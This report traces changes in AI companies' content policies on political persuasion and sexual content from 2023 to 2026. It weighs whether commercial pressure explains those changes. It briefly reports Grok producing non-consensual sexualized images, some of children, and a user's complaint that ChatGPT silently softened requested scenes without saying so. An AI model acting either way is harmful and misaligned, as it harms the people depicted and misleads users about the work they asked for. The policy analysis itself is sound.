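# Changes in AI Content Policies Across Releases and the Role of Commercial Pressure

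## What an AI content policy consists of and how it can change

An AI content policy is the full set of rules, published or not, that a company uses to decide what its chatbot will write, draw or discuss and what customers may do with the results. It includes contract terms, a description of the good answers that engineers train the model to give, and software that can block a reply before the user sees it. Companies revise all of these often. The changelog in *Usage policies* (2026), the contract terms of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The oldest entry concerns a ban on tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts, and the newest covers, among other things, protections for minors and approval for national security customers.

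The contract terms are only one layer, though, and a reader who compares nothing else will miss many of the changes that users notice.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a volunteer on a mayoral campaign asks ChatGPT for a letter that will win the vote of a specific person, whom the volunteer names and describes as a nurse worried about the local hospital closing. At least eight factors determine ChatGPT's response.

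The usage policy is the published contract that tells customers which uses the company forbids or restricts. OpenAI's has a single line against political campaigning, which a separate help article explains. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Its examples of forbidden uses include individualized messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one before it goes out, and the restriction covers every user, not only official campaigns. A volunteer who generates a letter to a voter is therefore probably in breach, even though one letter hardly looks like scale, and certainly is if the letter is one of two hundred. Talking points for a conversation on the voter's doorstep would be allowed, since OpenAI permits help with remarks that a person will deliver. OpenAI could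 change which of these uses it allows by editing the help article, without changing the usage policy.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has different election rules in its *Usage Policy*. They deal mainly with deception and disruption: hidden automation, false claims, impersonated candidates and voter suppression. This version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It has no clause against a truthful, openly signed letter to one voter, as long as the campaign obtained the voter's details properly. Asking a chatbot to write such a letter therefore probably breaks the other company's contract but not Anthropic's.

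A behaviour specification is a published document that sets out how a model should respond, whoever the customer is. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the model from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. One worked example is close to the volunteer's case. A user wants a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbor called John to turn him against the mayor, and the model should decline and offer an untargeted letter instead. Another example suggests that the volunteer could not get around this rule by arguing that a nurse's worry about a hospital is not an insecurity and that addressing it is ordinary politics. In that example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The approved reply still gives general arguments instead of tailored persuasion,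 because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they want to influence.

OpenAI also gives every rule a level of authority. This rule is at the top level, "root", which no customer can override. OpenAI could move it to the lower "developer" level without changing its wording, and a firm that sells campaign software built on the model could then switch it off with one instruction.

A specification has no effect until a model is trained to follow it, and that training is imprecise. OpenAI usually writes its specification for behaviour up to three months ahead, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Training may lag behind, teach something unintended, or fail to cover an odd situation. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own published specifications. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since retired from ChatGPT, scored 79% on average and lower on avoiding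 political manipulation. A volunteer in 2025 therefore had some chance of getting the forbidden letter. Better training would remove that chance without any new rule.

The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints even-handedly and, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), repeats the instruction in the system prompt of every Claude.ai conversation. One of Anthropic's published prompts also instructs Claude to avoid persuasive writing that attributes invented quotes to real public figures, which would rule out a letter with a made-up endorsement from the governor. The published prompts are for Anthropic's consumer apps. A campaign software firm that uses the same model through Anthropic's programming interface supplies its own instructions,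 so its volunteers may get a different letter.

Outsiders cannot read all of this layer. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), asked Claude about a tool for ending abusive conversations and got back detailed rules that appear nowhere in the published prompt. Claude attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. (A model's account of its own instructions is not the best evidence, but the rules had to come from somewhere.)

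A moderation filter is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block them regardless of what the model itself would do. What it blocks may differ from what the written rules prohibit, and Anthropic warns users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. For example, a filter that blocks any message containing both a private person's name and a candidate's would stop the volunteer's letter after the model had written it. Companies can also alter an output instead of blocking it. In October 2026, OpenAI began turning requests for images of election interference into cartoon-style illustrations so that nobody would mistake them for photographs, according to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026). Its ban on election interference stayed in place.

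Age settings apply stricter rules to minors. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions self-harm, sexualized or violent roleplay, dangerous activities and substance misuse. It does not mention campaign letters, so a 16-year-old volunteer who asks for one presumably gets the same answer as an adult, but would not if OpenAI added political persuasion to the list. Where a company guesses age from account behaviour (age prediction), an adult mistaken for a teenager also gets the stricter rules.

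Some customers have special terms. OpenAI may grant partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions, and gives national security work as its example. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions in contracts with government customers, and it runs programs in which vetted cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards. Neither company advertises an exception for campaigns. If OpenAI granted one to a campaign vendor, that vendor's volunteers could get their letters while everyone else's requests failed, and no public document would need to change.

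Enforcement is the last layer. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of violations, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI also restricts and closes accounts, and hears appeals. OpenAI has more than once shifted from relying on earlier layers to relying on enforcement. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to monitoring for violations. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. If monitoring is the only safeguard, the volunteer's first letter gets written, and the company acts later if it notices.

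### Loosening, tightening and the baseline

A loosening is a change that allows a use or request the company did not allow before. A tightening is the reverse. Both terms apply to one use at a time, because a single revision often contains both. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a broad ban on lobbying and campaign content with narrower rules against deception and voter targeting, but it also added a section on malicious hacking. Judging whether that policy was looser overall requires deciding how much campaign writing matters relative to malware.

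Any comparison also needs a baseline, a dated version of a policy or model to compare later versions against. Cumulative change is the difference between the current rules or behaviour and those at a fixed earlier date, rather than those in the previous version. Suppose a company bars all campaign writing in January, then permits speeches in March, form letters in June and tailored letters in September. Each update adds only one modest exception, but comparing the September policy with the January one shows that the ban has nearly disappeared. Changes can also cancel out, as when a company loosens a rule and restores it three months later, leaving no cumulative change after two updates.

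How much a policy has changed can depend on which earlier version is used for comparison. An early version of Anthropic's usage policy prohibited advocacy for any candidate or party. Since that version, the volunteer's letter has gone from plainly forbidden to apparently acceptable. The change is smaller when measured from a later version, after the political rules were first loosened.

### Four ways that text and behaviour can move

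The published text and the product's behaviour do not always move together, and there are four cases to keep apart.

In the simplest case, a developer changes the written policy and the model's behaviour changes with it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Willison compared its published system prompt with the one for Fable 5 and found long new passages against reproducing song lyrics and drawing well-known characters. One passage includes a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl, in nearly the same words as the sample. Outsiders rarely see such a close link between a written rule and a reply, but Willison does not report trying the request on Fable 5, which might also have declined.

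In the second case the text changes and behaviour does not. Sometimes the company intends this. Anthropic rewrote its language on law enforcement in August 2025 and stated that the same uses remained allowed and prohibited, so counting changed sentences would show a policy change where the company intended none. At other times the model has not yet been trained to follow a new rule fully. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the document. A rising compliance score can therefore reflect changes to either one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that the company's models adhered to the specification much better than its best system of May 2024 had. It credited most of the gain to training and acknowledged that some might come from changes to the rules.

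A model's behaviour can also change when the policy text does not, sometimes unintentionally. For example, in June 2025 OpenAI released an update to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, to improve the length of its replies. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week because, it said, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Some deliberate changes reach the product before they reach the text. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress on 3 October 2025, and expanded the Model Spec's guidance on mental health on 27 October. Other deliberate changes affect the product around the model. In February 2025, heise online's *Model Specs* reported that OpenAI had recently removed warnings that told ChatGPT users when a topic was sensitive.

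The fourth case is the easiest to overlook, because neither the text nor the model's willingness changes. The model gets better, so an old permission covers more. The campaigning line in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the same wording in November 2025 as it did a year later. OpenAI's current guidance lets campaigns use its tools to organize and analyze their data. That permission amounts to help with a spreadsheet when the model is weak, but may amount to most of an analyst's job when it is strong. Before launching two models in spring 2026, Anthropic tested a related ability: whether models could plan and run a political influence operation from start to finish. With safeguards removed, only the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic forbids such operations, and with safeguards in place its latest models refused nearly every task. But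 legitimate campaign work also uses the ability to plan and run a campaign in many steps.

Improvements in a model's abilities can also prompt a new rule. Willison guesses that Anthropic had not previously restricted drawings of copyrighted characters because Claude, which draws by writing code, used to draw too badly for it to matter.

### What counts as commercial pressure

In this report, commercial pressure means the influence of revenue, user numbers, competitors, investors, advertisers and large customers on a company's decisions. It excludes pressure from courts and regulators, even though lawsuits and fines cost money. If the term covered everything that costs a company money, no policy change could count as evidence against a commercial explanation.

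The boundary is still hard to draw in practice. Anthropic said it loosened its rules on political content in 2025 because users had told it that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Some of those users are also paying customers, so the explanation is consistent with both correcting a bad rule and protecting sales. The song-lyrics rule looks more like a response to legal pressure, though this is an inference from timing. Willison noticed that the rule appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

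Companies' own statements do not settle the matter either. OpenAI has committed to optimizing its model's responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but that commitment covers what the model aims for in a conversation, not why staff decide that a kind of request is acceptable. The most suggestive line on that subject in OpenAI's specification is about other firms. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. The same reasoning probably applies to OpenAI itself at least sometimes.

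None of this shows that commercial pressure caused any particular change. Researchers should test that hypothesis separately for each change, against other explanations such as new law, better safeguards or an honest correction of a rule that was too broad. The test needs a prediction that the other explanations do not make. For example, if commercial pressure is the cause, a company should loosen restrictions first where competitors are taking its customers, and keep equally risky content restricted where there is no market for it.

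## Sexual content: relaxations, reversals and a rule that did not move

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. By the end of March 2026 the company had shelved the plan. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, allowed far more than OpenAI proposed and then had to restrict some of it. Anthropic did not change the wording of the ban it published in June 2024.

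### From a refusal to a "steamy" story

OpenAI started with a complete ban on sexual content. Brown (2024), in the magazine Reason, described the ban as still in force in May 2024, when the company published the first draft of its Model Spec. The draft barred the model from producing content that would be out of place in a professional conversation, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. But OpenAI added a comment that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content in age-appropriate contexts. Quartz reported that some commentators took this to mean pornography was on the way. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it was "carefully exploring conversations about sexuality".

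OpenAI has since loosened the rule slightly, as can be seen in a worked example it kept. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex in a train. In May 2024, according to GZERO Media, the approved reply was "Sorry, I can't help with that." In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) approved a reply in which the model declines to be sexually explicit but writes a story that is "non-graphic but still steamy". An explicit story is a violation in both versions.

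The main revision between those dates came in February 2025. It sorted risky content into three groups, which the blogger Mowshowitz summarized in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The "prohibited" group, which the model must never produce, included only sexual content involving minors. The "restricted" group included dangerous information and sensitive personal data. The "sensitive" group included erotica and gore, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts.

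OpenAI's announcement of this revision focused on intellectual freedom, with examples about bomb-making, privacy, and politically or culturally sensitive questions. It did not mention erotica. Users found the change anyway, and many seem to have read too much into it. Futurism's *Delayed Climax* quotes the sentence that excited them: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". In ordinary English that means all other sexual content is allowed, but in the Model Spec it means only that such content is outside the strictest group.

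One user quoted by Futurism complained that the filters had eased for a while, but that the model then went back to using metaphors to obscure explicit scenes. If accurate, this is an example of non-explicit refusal, where the model leaves out or changes what the user asked for without telling the user. But this is a single forum complaint, and the user may have misunderstood what the rules promised.

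OpenAI made a less visible change in September 2025, when it rearranged the levels of authority in the Model Spec. It created a separate "system" level directly below "root", for rules that OpenAI can override with its own message but developers and users cannot. OpenAI gives the user's age as one reason to vary these rules. The erotica rule was at the system level by late October, so OpenAI could allow erotica for adults without editing the rule, but a company building an adult fiction app on the same model could not allow it. The new level suits an adult mode well, but OpenAI probably didn't create it for erotica, since it mostly attributes the September revision to the needs of AI agents in its release notes.

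The comment next to the rule also changed. In May 2024 OpenAI was exploring whether it could offer such content, but in October 2025 it was exploring how to let people generate erotica and gore, with a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It said many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode".

### The adult mode that never launched

In an August 2025 podcast, Altman said that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal. He was proud that it had resisted, citing the absence of a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, but added, "But sometimes we do get tempted." *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts these remarks with the announcement two months later that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Altman did not strictly contradict himself, since allowing ChatGPT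 to write erotica is different from giving it a sexual avatar, but he had named sexual features as a commercial temptation shortly before announcing one.

OpenAI planned to release adult mode at the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Some users expected it in December 2025. OpenAI delayed it several times, and in early March 2026 postponed it again without setting a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reprinted a spokesperson's explanation that the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. The spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

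The Wall Street Journal then reported on the internal dispute, and Engadget summarized its findings. OpenAI had limited the feature to text, so ChatGPT would hold lewd conversations but would not produce explicit images, audio or video. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. OpenAI had also gone ahead despite a unanimous warning from the eight researchers and experts on its own council on wellbeing and AI. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access to it. One member said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

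Restricting the feature to text makes sense as a response to deepfakes, since ChatGPT would not produce sexual pictures of anyone. But it does very little to address the council's objections, which were about conversation.

In late March OpenAI dropped the plan. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* attributes this to concern among investors and internal teams. The investors had watched Grok generate child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI was worried about minors because its age prediction was wrong more than 10% of the time. Axios names no source for either concern, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. The only reason OpenAI had given on the record was its early March explanation about priorities.

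### How age prediction works, and what a 10% error rate means

Age prediction uses a classifier to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's January 2026 description of its system lists signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. The company chooses a cut-off, and accounts on one side of it get the stricter settings for teenagers. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by submitting a selfie to an outside identity-checking company.

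The system has been rolling out worldwide since January 2026, and Tom's Guide noted complaints from adults it had classed as teens. Complaints about the opposite mistake are much less likely, because a 15-year-old classed as an adult has no reason to tell anyone. User feedback therefore helps correct the first mistake but does almost nothing about the second, which is the one that matters for erotica.

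Suppose an invented service has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors.

- If the classifier takes 10% of the minors for adults, 100,000 minors get adult settings.
- If it also takes 10% of the 9 million adults for minors, 900,000 adults get teen settings and 8.1 million keep adult ones.
- The adult side then has 8.2 million people on it, and about 1.2% of them are minors.

From this result, one side of the debate could accurately say that almost 99 in 100 people with adult settings would be adults, and the other that one minor in ten would have adult settings.

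The calculation needs the error rate among minors. An overall error rate is much less useful. On this service, an overall rate of 10% means 1 million mistakes, which could all be adults wrongly locked out or could be every minor on the service wrongly let through. Axios' figure could be either kind of rate. The Wall Street Journal's figure, as relayed by Engadget, is more useful because it is the rate among minors. At one point the system was classing minors as adults about 12% of the time, which would be 120,000 minors on the invented service.

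OpenAI can reduce the number of minors who get adult settings by using a stricter cut-off, but that would also misclassify more adults as minors. If a stricter cut-off misclassified 2% of minors and 30% of adults, only 20,000 minors would get adult settings, but 2.7 million adults would have to prove their age or go without them.

Engadget also applied the 12% error rate to the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT every week, and concluded that millions of minors would have been accessing erotic chats. This is probably an overestimate. The system would have treated 12 million teenagers as adults, but nobody knows how many of them would have asked for erotica. Many are probably 16 or 17, since their behaviour is the hardest to tell from an adult's. Altman had also promised erotica to *verified* adults, and errors in prediction would have mattered much less if OpenAI had demanded proof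 of age from everyone who wanted it. With prediction alone, the only barrier would have failed for 12% of minors. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will be foolproof.

### The dispute over adult freedom, minors and dependence

Altman defended the plan on principle, writing that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and that letting people use AI in the ways they want is an important part of its mission. He compared the plan to restricting R-rated films to adults. OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others, he said, and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently.

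Users made a more practical case. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, demands an age-verified adult mode and accuses the company of sterilizing art. The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* argues that it makes little sense for a model to act as if human sexuality were limited to the basic facts of reproduction. It adds that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings. If so, the ban failed to prevent the behaviour and left it without rules designed for it.

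The same post also warns against having no limits at all. Its author found that users of truly unrestricted models can easily overstep their own boundaries and get hurt. The author also worries that a model that plays along with nearly every legal roleplay would give all the power to the user, and that simulated consent could leave people with a distorted idea of what these systems are. The post proposes only user education, warnings before a chat and perhaps gentle reminders during it.

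The businessman Mark Cuban attacked the plan because he did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough". He predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT, which would hurt the business. He also worried that erotica from a chatbot might harm young adults because, he said, nobody yet knows how addictive these models can be. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, also criticized the decision.

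Better age checks would at least partly address the objection about minors, but not the one about dependence, since a lonely 40-year-old can become dependent too. Altman's comparison with films is weakest on dependence, because a film does not remember the viewer or reply. The best counterargument is that adults are allowed to do many things that are bad for some of them, and that OpenAI would need evidence of unusual harm before treating this one differently.

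That evidence is thin. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 1,012 US adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, in which nearly a third reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Axios cites Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which found that about one in five had chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner. The results are hard to reconcile, because fewer people should have had a relationship with a chatbot than have ever tried a romantic chat. Neither figure measures dependence. The council's warning rested partly on deaths, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT. Such cases show how bad the outcome can be, but not how often it happens or whether erotica would make it more common.

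In the same month as Altman's promise, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Model Spec that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Since system-level permissions cannot override root-level rules, that section would have applied in adult mode too. ChatGPT could have written a sex scene for a user, but it would have broken OpenAI's rules if it had played a jealous lover and urged the user to drop their friends.

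### What OpenAI allows at the end of 2026

OpenAI's contract with its customers does not ban erotica about consenting adults. The usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 forbids sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, in the same words OpenAI used in October 2025. It also forbids any sexualization of minors, sexual roleplay by minors, and exposing minors to sexual content. OpenAI's child-safety rules prohibit developers who build tools for minors from allowing even suggestive material. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no changes concerning sexual content for adults.

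The October 2025 Model Spec is stricter than the contract. Under it, the model should not generate erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate. The model may also transform what the user supplies, so it can translate or proofread a novelist's explicit chapter as long as it adds nothing explicit. A novelist who wants a new explicit scene has to rely on the exception for artistic contexts, and the train example suggests that asking for a story is not enough. OpenAI leaves it unclear whether the same request would be enough in the middle of a serious manuscript.

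OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, rewrites the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. OpenAI's release notes for the two intervening revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, concern teenagers and various smaller matters and announce nothing about adult erotica. So the October 2025 rule probably still holds in substance.

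Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a September article in a Brazilian newspaper, also found that ChatGPT still restricted requests for explicit content. It described adult mode as having no launch date but not cancelled, whereas Axios had written of companies "abandoning" the adult industry. Both descriptions fit, since OpenAI has neither launched the feature nor renounced the principle behind it.

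In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 with tighter limits on explicit sexual content. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) interpreted the launch as an admission that the adult version is harmful. Bonifacic (2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested the teen version and called it an unacceptable risk.

Since May 2024, the overall change for adults who ask ChatGPT for erotica has been modest. They get a tamer story instead of a refusal, and can get explicit material in some contexts that OpenAI has only loosely defined.

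### Grok's image scandal and Meta's internal rules

xAI launched first and added limits later. In July 2025 it gave Grok animated companions, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character with a sexualized mode. In August it added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. Some of the images were of children.

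On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service, which was a fair description, since subscribers could still make the same images. Within a week X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. Axios reports that users could still create non-consensual sexualized images after a safety patch.

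An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* left customers free to use the service as they saw fit if they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails, and it named the sexualization of children as an example of illegal use. The failure was in the product rather than in a loosely written rule about children. xAI had permitted sexualized images in general without reliable filters for who was in a picture, how old they were and whether they had consented. OpenAI's text-only plan would have avoided most of that risk, but the Grok scandal still helped to end it. Investors may have been reacting to sexual content as a whole rather than to OpenAI's plan.

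In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages allowing this were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Removing the passages clearly tightened the policy, but nobody outside Meta can say whether Meta had loosened it earlier. The passages may have replaced a stricter rule or been there from the first draft. With OpenAI, an outsider can compare two dated versions and see that "whether" has become "how". Meta published no earlier version to compare against, and without the leak both the permission and its removal would have gone unnoticed.

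### Anthropic's unchanged clause

Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy had four prohibitions on sexually explicit content. Customers could not use Claude to portray sex acts or ask it to do so, and could not have it write about fetishes or sexual fantasies. They also could not use it to portray, encourage or assist incest or bestiality, or have erotic conversations with it.

Anthropic's policy of November 2026 has the same four, word for word. They are so broad that, taken literally, they forbid a novelist from asking for a love scene, and unlike OpenAI's Model Spec, they make no exception for art. During the same period, Anthropic loosened its equally broad ban on campaign content, partly because it got in the way of legitimate writing. A novelist could make the same complaint about this clause.

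Anthropic may have kept the clause because it thinks the clause is right. It may also have little to gain from changing it, because it earns most of its money from businesses and few of them want erotica. Since either reason could explain the unchanged clause, the clause alone doesn't show that Anthropic resisted commercial pressure. Keeping the clause would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had been losing many customers to a competitor that allowed erotica.

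Anthropic did change the rules around the clause, both tightening and loosening them. It added an explicit ban on non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated material and tools for making it. It extended its ban on fetishizing minors to cover sexualizing them, including in fiction and roleplay, and defined a minor as anyone under 18 in any country. It also specified that its prohibitions do not exclude whole industries, so a sex toy retailer can presumably use Claude for bookkeeping.

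Anthropic also narrowed its rule on sexual violence. In June 2024 it forbade any content "depicting sexual violence". The 2026 policy forbids promoting, trivializing or glorifying it. A novel that treats a rape seriously and without explicit detail probably violated the old wording but is probably acceptable under the new one. A reader who checked only the section headed "sexually explicit content" would have missed the change.

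## Political content and persuasion: clause-by-clause changes

Anthropic rewrote its political rules twice but left its ban on sexual content unchanged. In June 2024, its customers could not use Claude to argue for any candidate, party or position. Since November 2026, they can apparently use it to write a different letter to every voter in a district, as long as the letters are truthful. OpenAI's contract still forbids political campaigning, as it did in 2023, but OpenAI now defines the term in a help article, and the definition leaves out much of what campaigns do.

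### Anthropic's political rules, version by version

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026.

The 2023 version barred political campaigning and lobbying. According to Sumability's *Anthropic Sets Policy Restricting Political Use of Claude Chatbot*, a news digest, candidates could not have Claude impersonate them or use it for targeted campaigns. Anthropic explained the ban mostly in retrospect, writing in August 2025 that a broad prohibition had been appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content might influence democratic processes.

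Anthropic said it made the 2024 revision for "greater clarity". The June 2024 text clearly forbids customers to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and it forbids lobbying, which includes writing to officials about a bill. Taken literally, "issue or position" would stop a tenants' association from asking Claude for a leaflet in favour of smoke alarms. Anthropic probably never enforced the clause that far, but a cautious company lawyer would have had to read it that way. Whether the 2024 text also tightened the policy depends on how much "campaigning" had covered in 2023.

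In September 2025 Anthropic dropped its general bans on advocacy and lobbying because the blanket ban had interfered with legitimate uses. It kept three narrower bans, on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting. The targeting clause barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic said the new rules would prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". If targeting is wrong because it is invasive, a campaign cannot defend it by saying its letters are true. The 2025 text therefore still forbade the letter to the nurse worried about her hospital.

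The 2026 version has no targeting clause. Cornelißen's German guide for product teams, *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), also notes that the blanket ban on personalized voter outreach is gone. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revision as clarification and the political part as a refocusing of the elections section. Anthropic says it has refined its political restrictions in every version and revises the policy each year in response to what its models can do and what customers tell it. "Clarification" is a poor description of this change, because the targeting clause was already clear and Anthropic removed it.

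Anthropic may have stopped emphasizing the clause earlier. When it summarized its election rules earlier in 2026, it listed deceptive campaigns, fake content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting, but not targeting, which was still forbidden. This is only a hint, since summaries omit things for many reasons.

Other clauses still limit what a campaign can do with data about voters. Anthropic forbids customers from collecting private information without permission, or tracking people through their online activities, communications or associations without their consent, even if somebody else collected the data. A campaign that fed voters' social media posts to Claude would probably break that rule. But the ban on compiling profiles for third parties applies only to profiles made "in furtherance of" some other prohibited use, and truthful persuasion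 is no longer prohibited. So a campaign can probably have Claude sort voters and write to each one, using the public voter register and what its canvassers heard on doorsteps.

Chatbots for candidates have also become easier to deploy. The 2026 text bars systems that "falsely appear" to come from a candidate and requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A candidate who openly launches a chatbot seems to satisfy both rules. Likewise, Anthropic prohibits mass automated calls and messages to voters only if they conceal their artificial origin.

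Anthropic also loosened its rules on news, though less obviously. Until November 2026, customers who used Claude to automatically publish media content had to disclose the use of AI and have a qualified person review the content. Rijo points out that Anthropic's list of high-risk uses no longer includes this category. An openly partisan news site written by Claude therefore no longer needs a human editor or an AI label under those requirements, as long as its owners do not hide who they are.

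### The new section on deceptive campaigns

Anthropic added a section against deceptive campaigns in the same revision. It bars fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsorship, networks of websites falsely presented as independent, and tools for running any of these. Anthropic said it added the section because state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and influence operations are one of its seven subjects.

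Anthropic says the policy already prohibited this activity in rules scattered across several sections, and that is largely right. Its June 2024 text already forbade fake personas and fake reviews, though Rijo includes fake reviews in what he calls a new ban. Some of the detail is new, especially a rule against creating websites that pose as unconnected sources so that search engines and chatbots will repeat their claims. The section also covers commercial deception, so it applies to a company that secretly pays for a "citizens' campaign" against a packaging tax as clearly as it would to a political party.

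Reporters gave different accounts of whether the revision tightened the rules. Shanklin's Engadget report, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), described Anthropic as tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. Rijo opened with the new ban on manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use, then covered the rules Anthropic had removed, and judged that some rules were now narrower and others wider. Rijo's account is more accurate, because the revision loosened the rules for honest campaigns and tightened them at most modestly for covert ones.

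The phrase "ahead of the midterms" is also a little misleading. Anthropic published the policy on 8 October, but it took effect on 12 November, nine days after the election, so the targeting ban applied to campaigns throughout the 2026 midterms. This timing makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the policy to earn money from those campaigns, though it could still earn money from the next election cycle.

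Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that violated the election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or one conversation in 50,000. That is about five conversations in a sample of this size, so the estimate is rough. The figure also comes from Anthropic's consumer app, whereas a firm selling campaign software would use the programming interface. One conversation can produce a template for 100,000 messages, so a low share of conversations does not guarantee a small effect on voters.

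### OpenAI's campaigning rule before 2025

A developer recalled in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, that the company's early rules prohibited political use and gave fundraising emails as an example. After the New York Times asked about the rules, OpenAI changed the text to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials". Kim Malfacini, an OpenAI employee who had helped write the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use the company's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow".

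The developer asked what "scaled" meant. According to the post, most political fundraising emails in the United States come from firms that write for dozens of campaigns at once. The developer asked whether such a firm could use GPT, or only the campaigns themselves.

Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* summarizes the rules in place by March 2023 as covering high-volume campaign material, material aimed at specific demographics, campaign chatbots, and political advocacy or lobbying, with an exception for grassroots advocacy campaigns. OpenAI applied the rules to at least one business. Semafor reported on its dispute with FiscalNote, a Washington company whose VoterVoice product helps well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected offices. OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests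 for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text.

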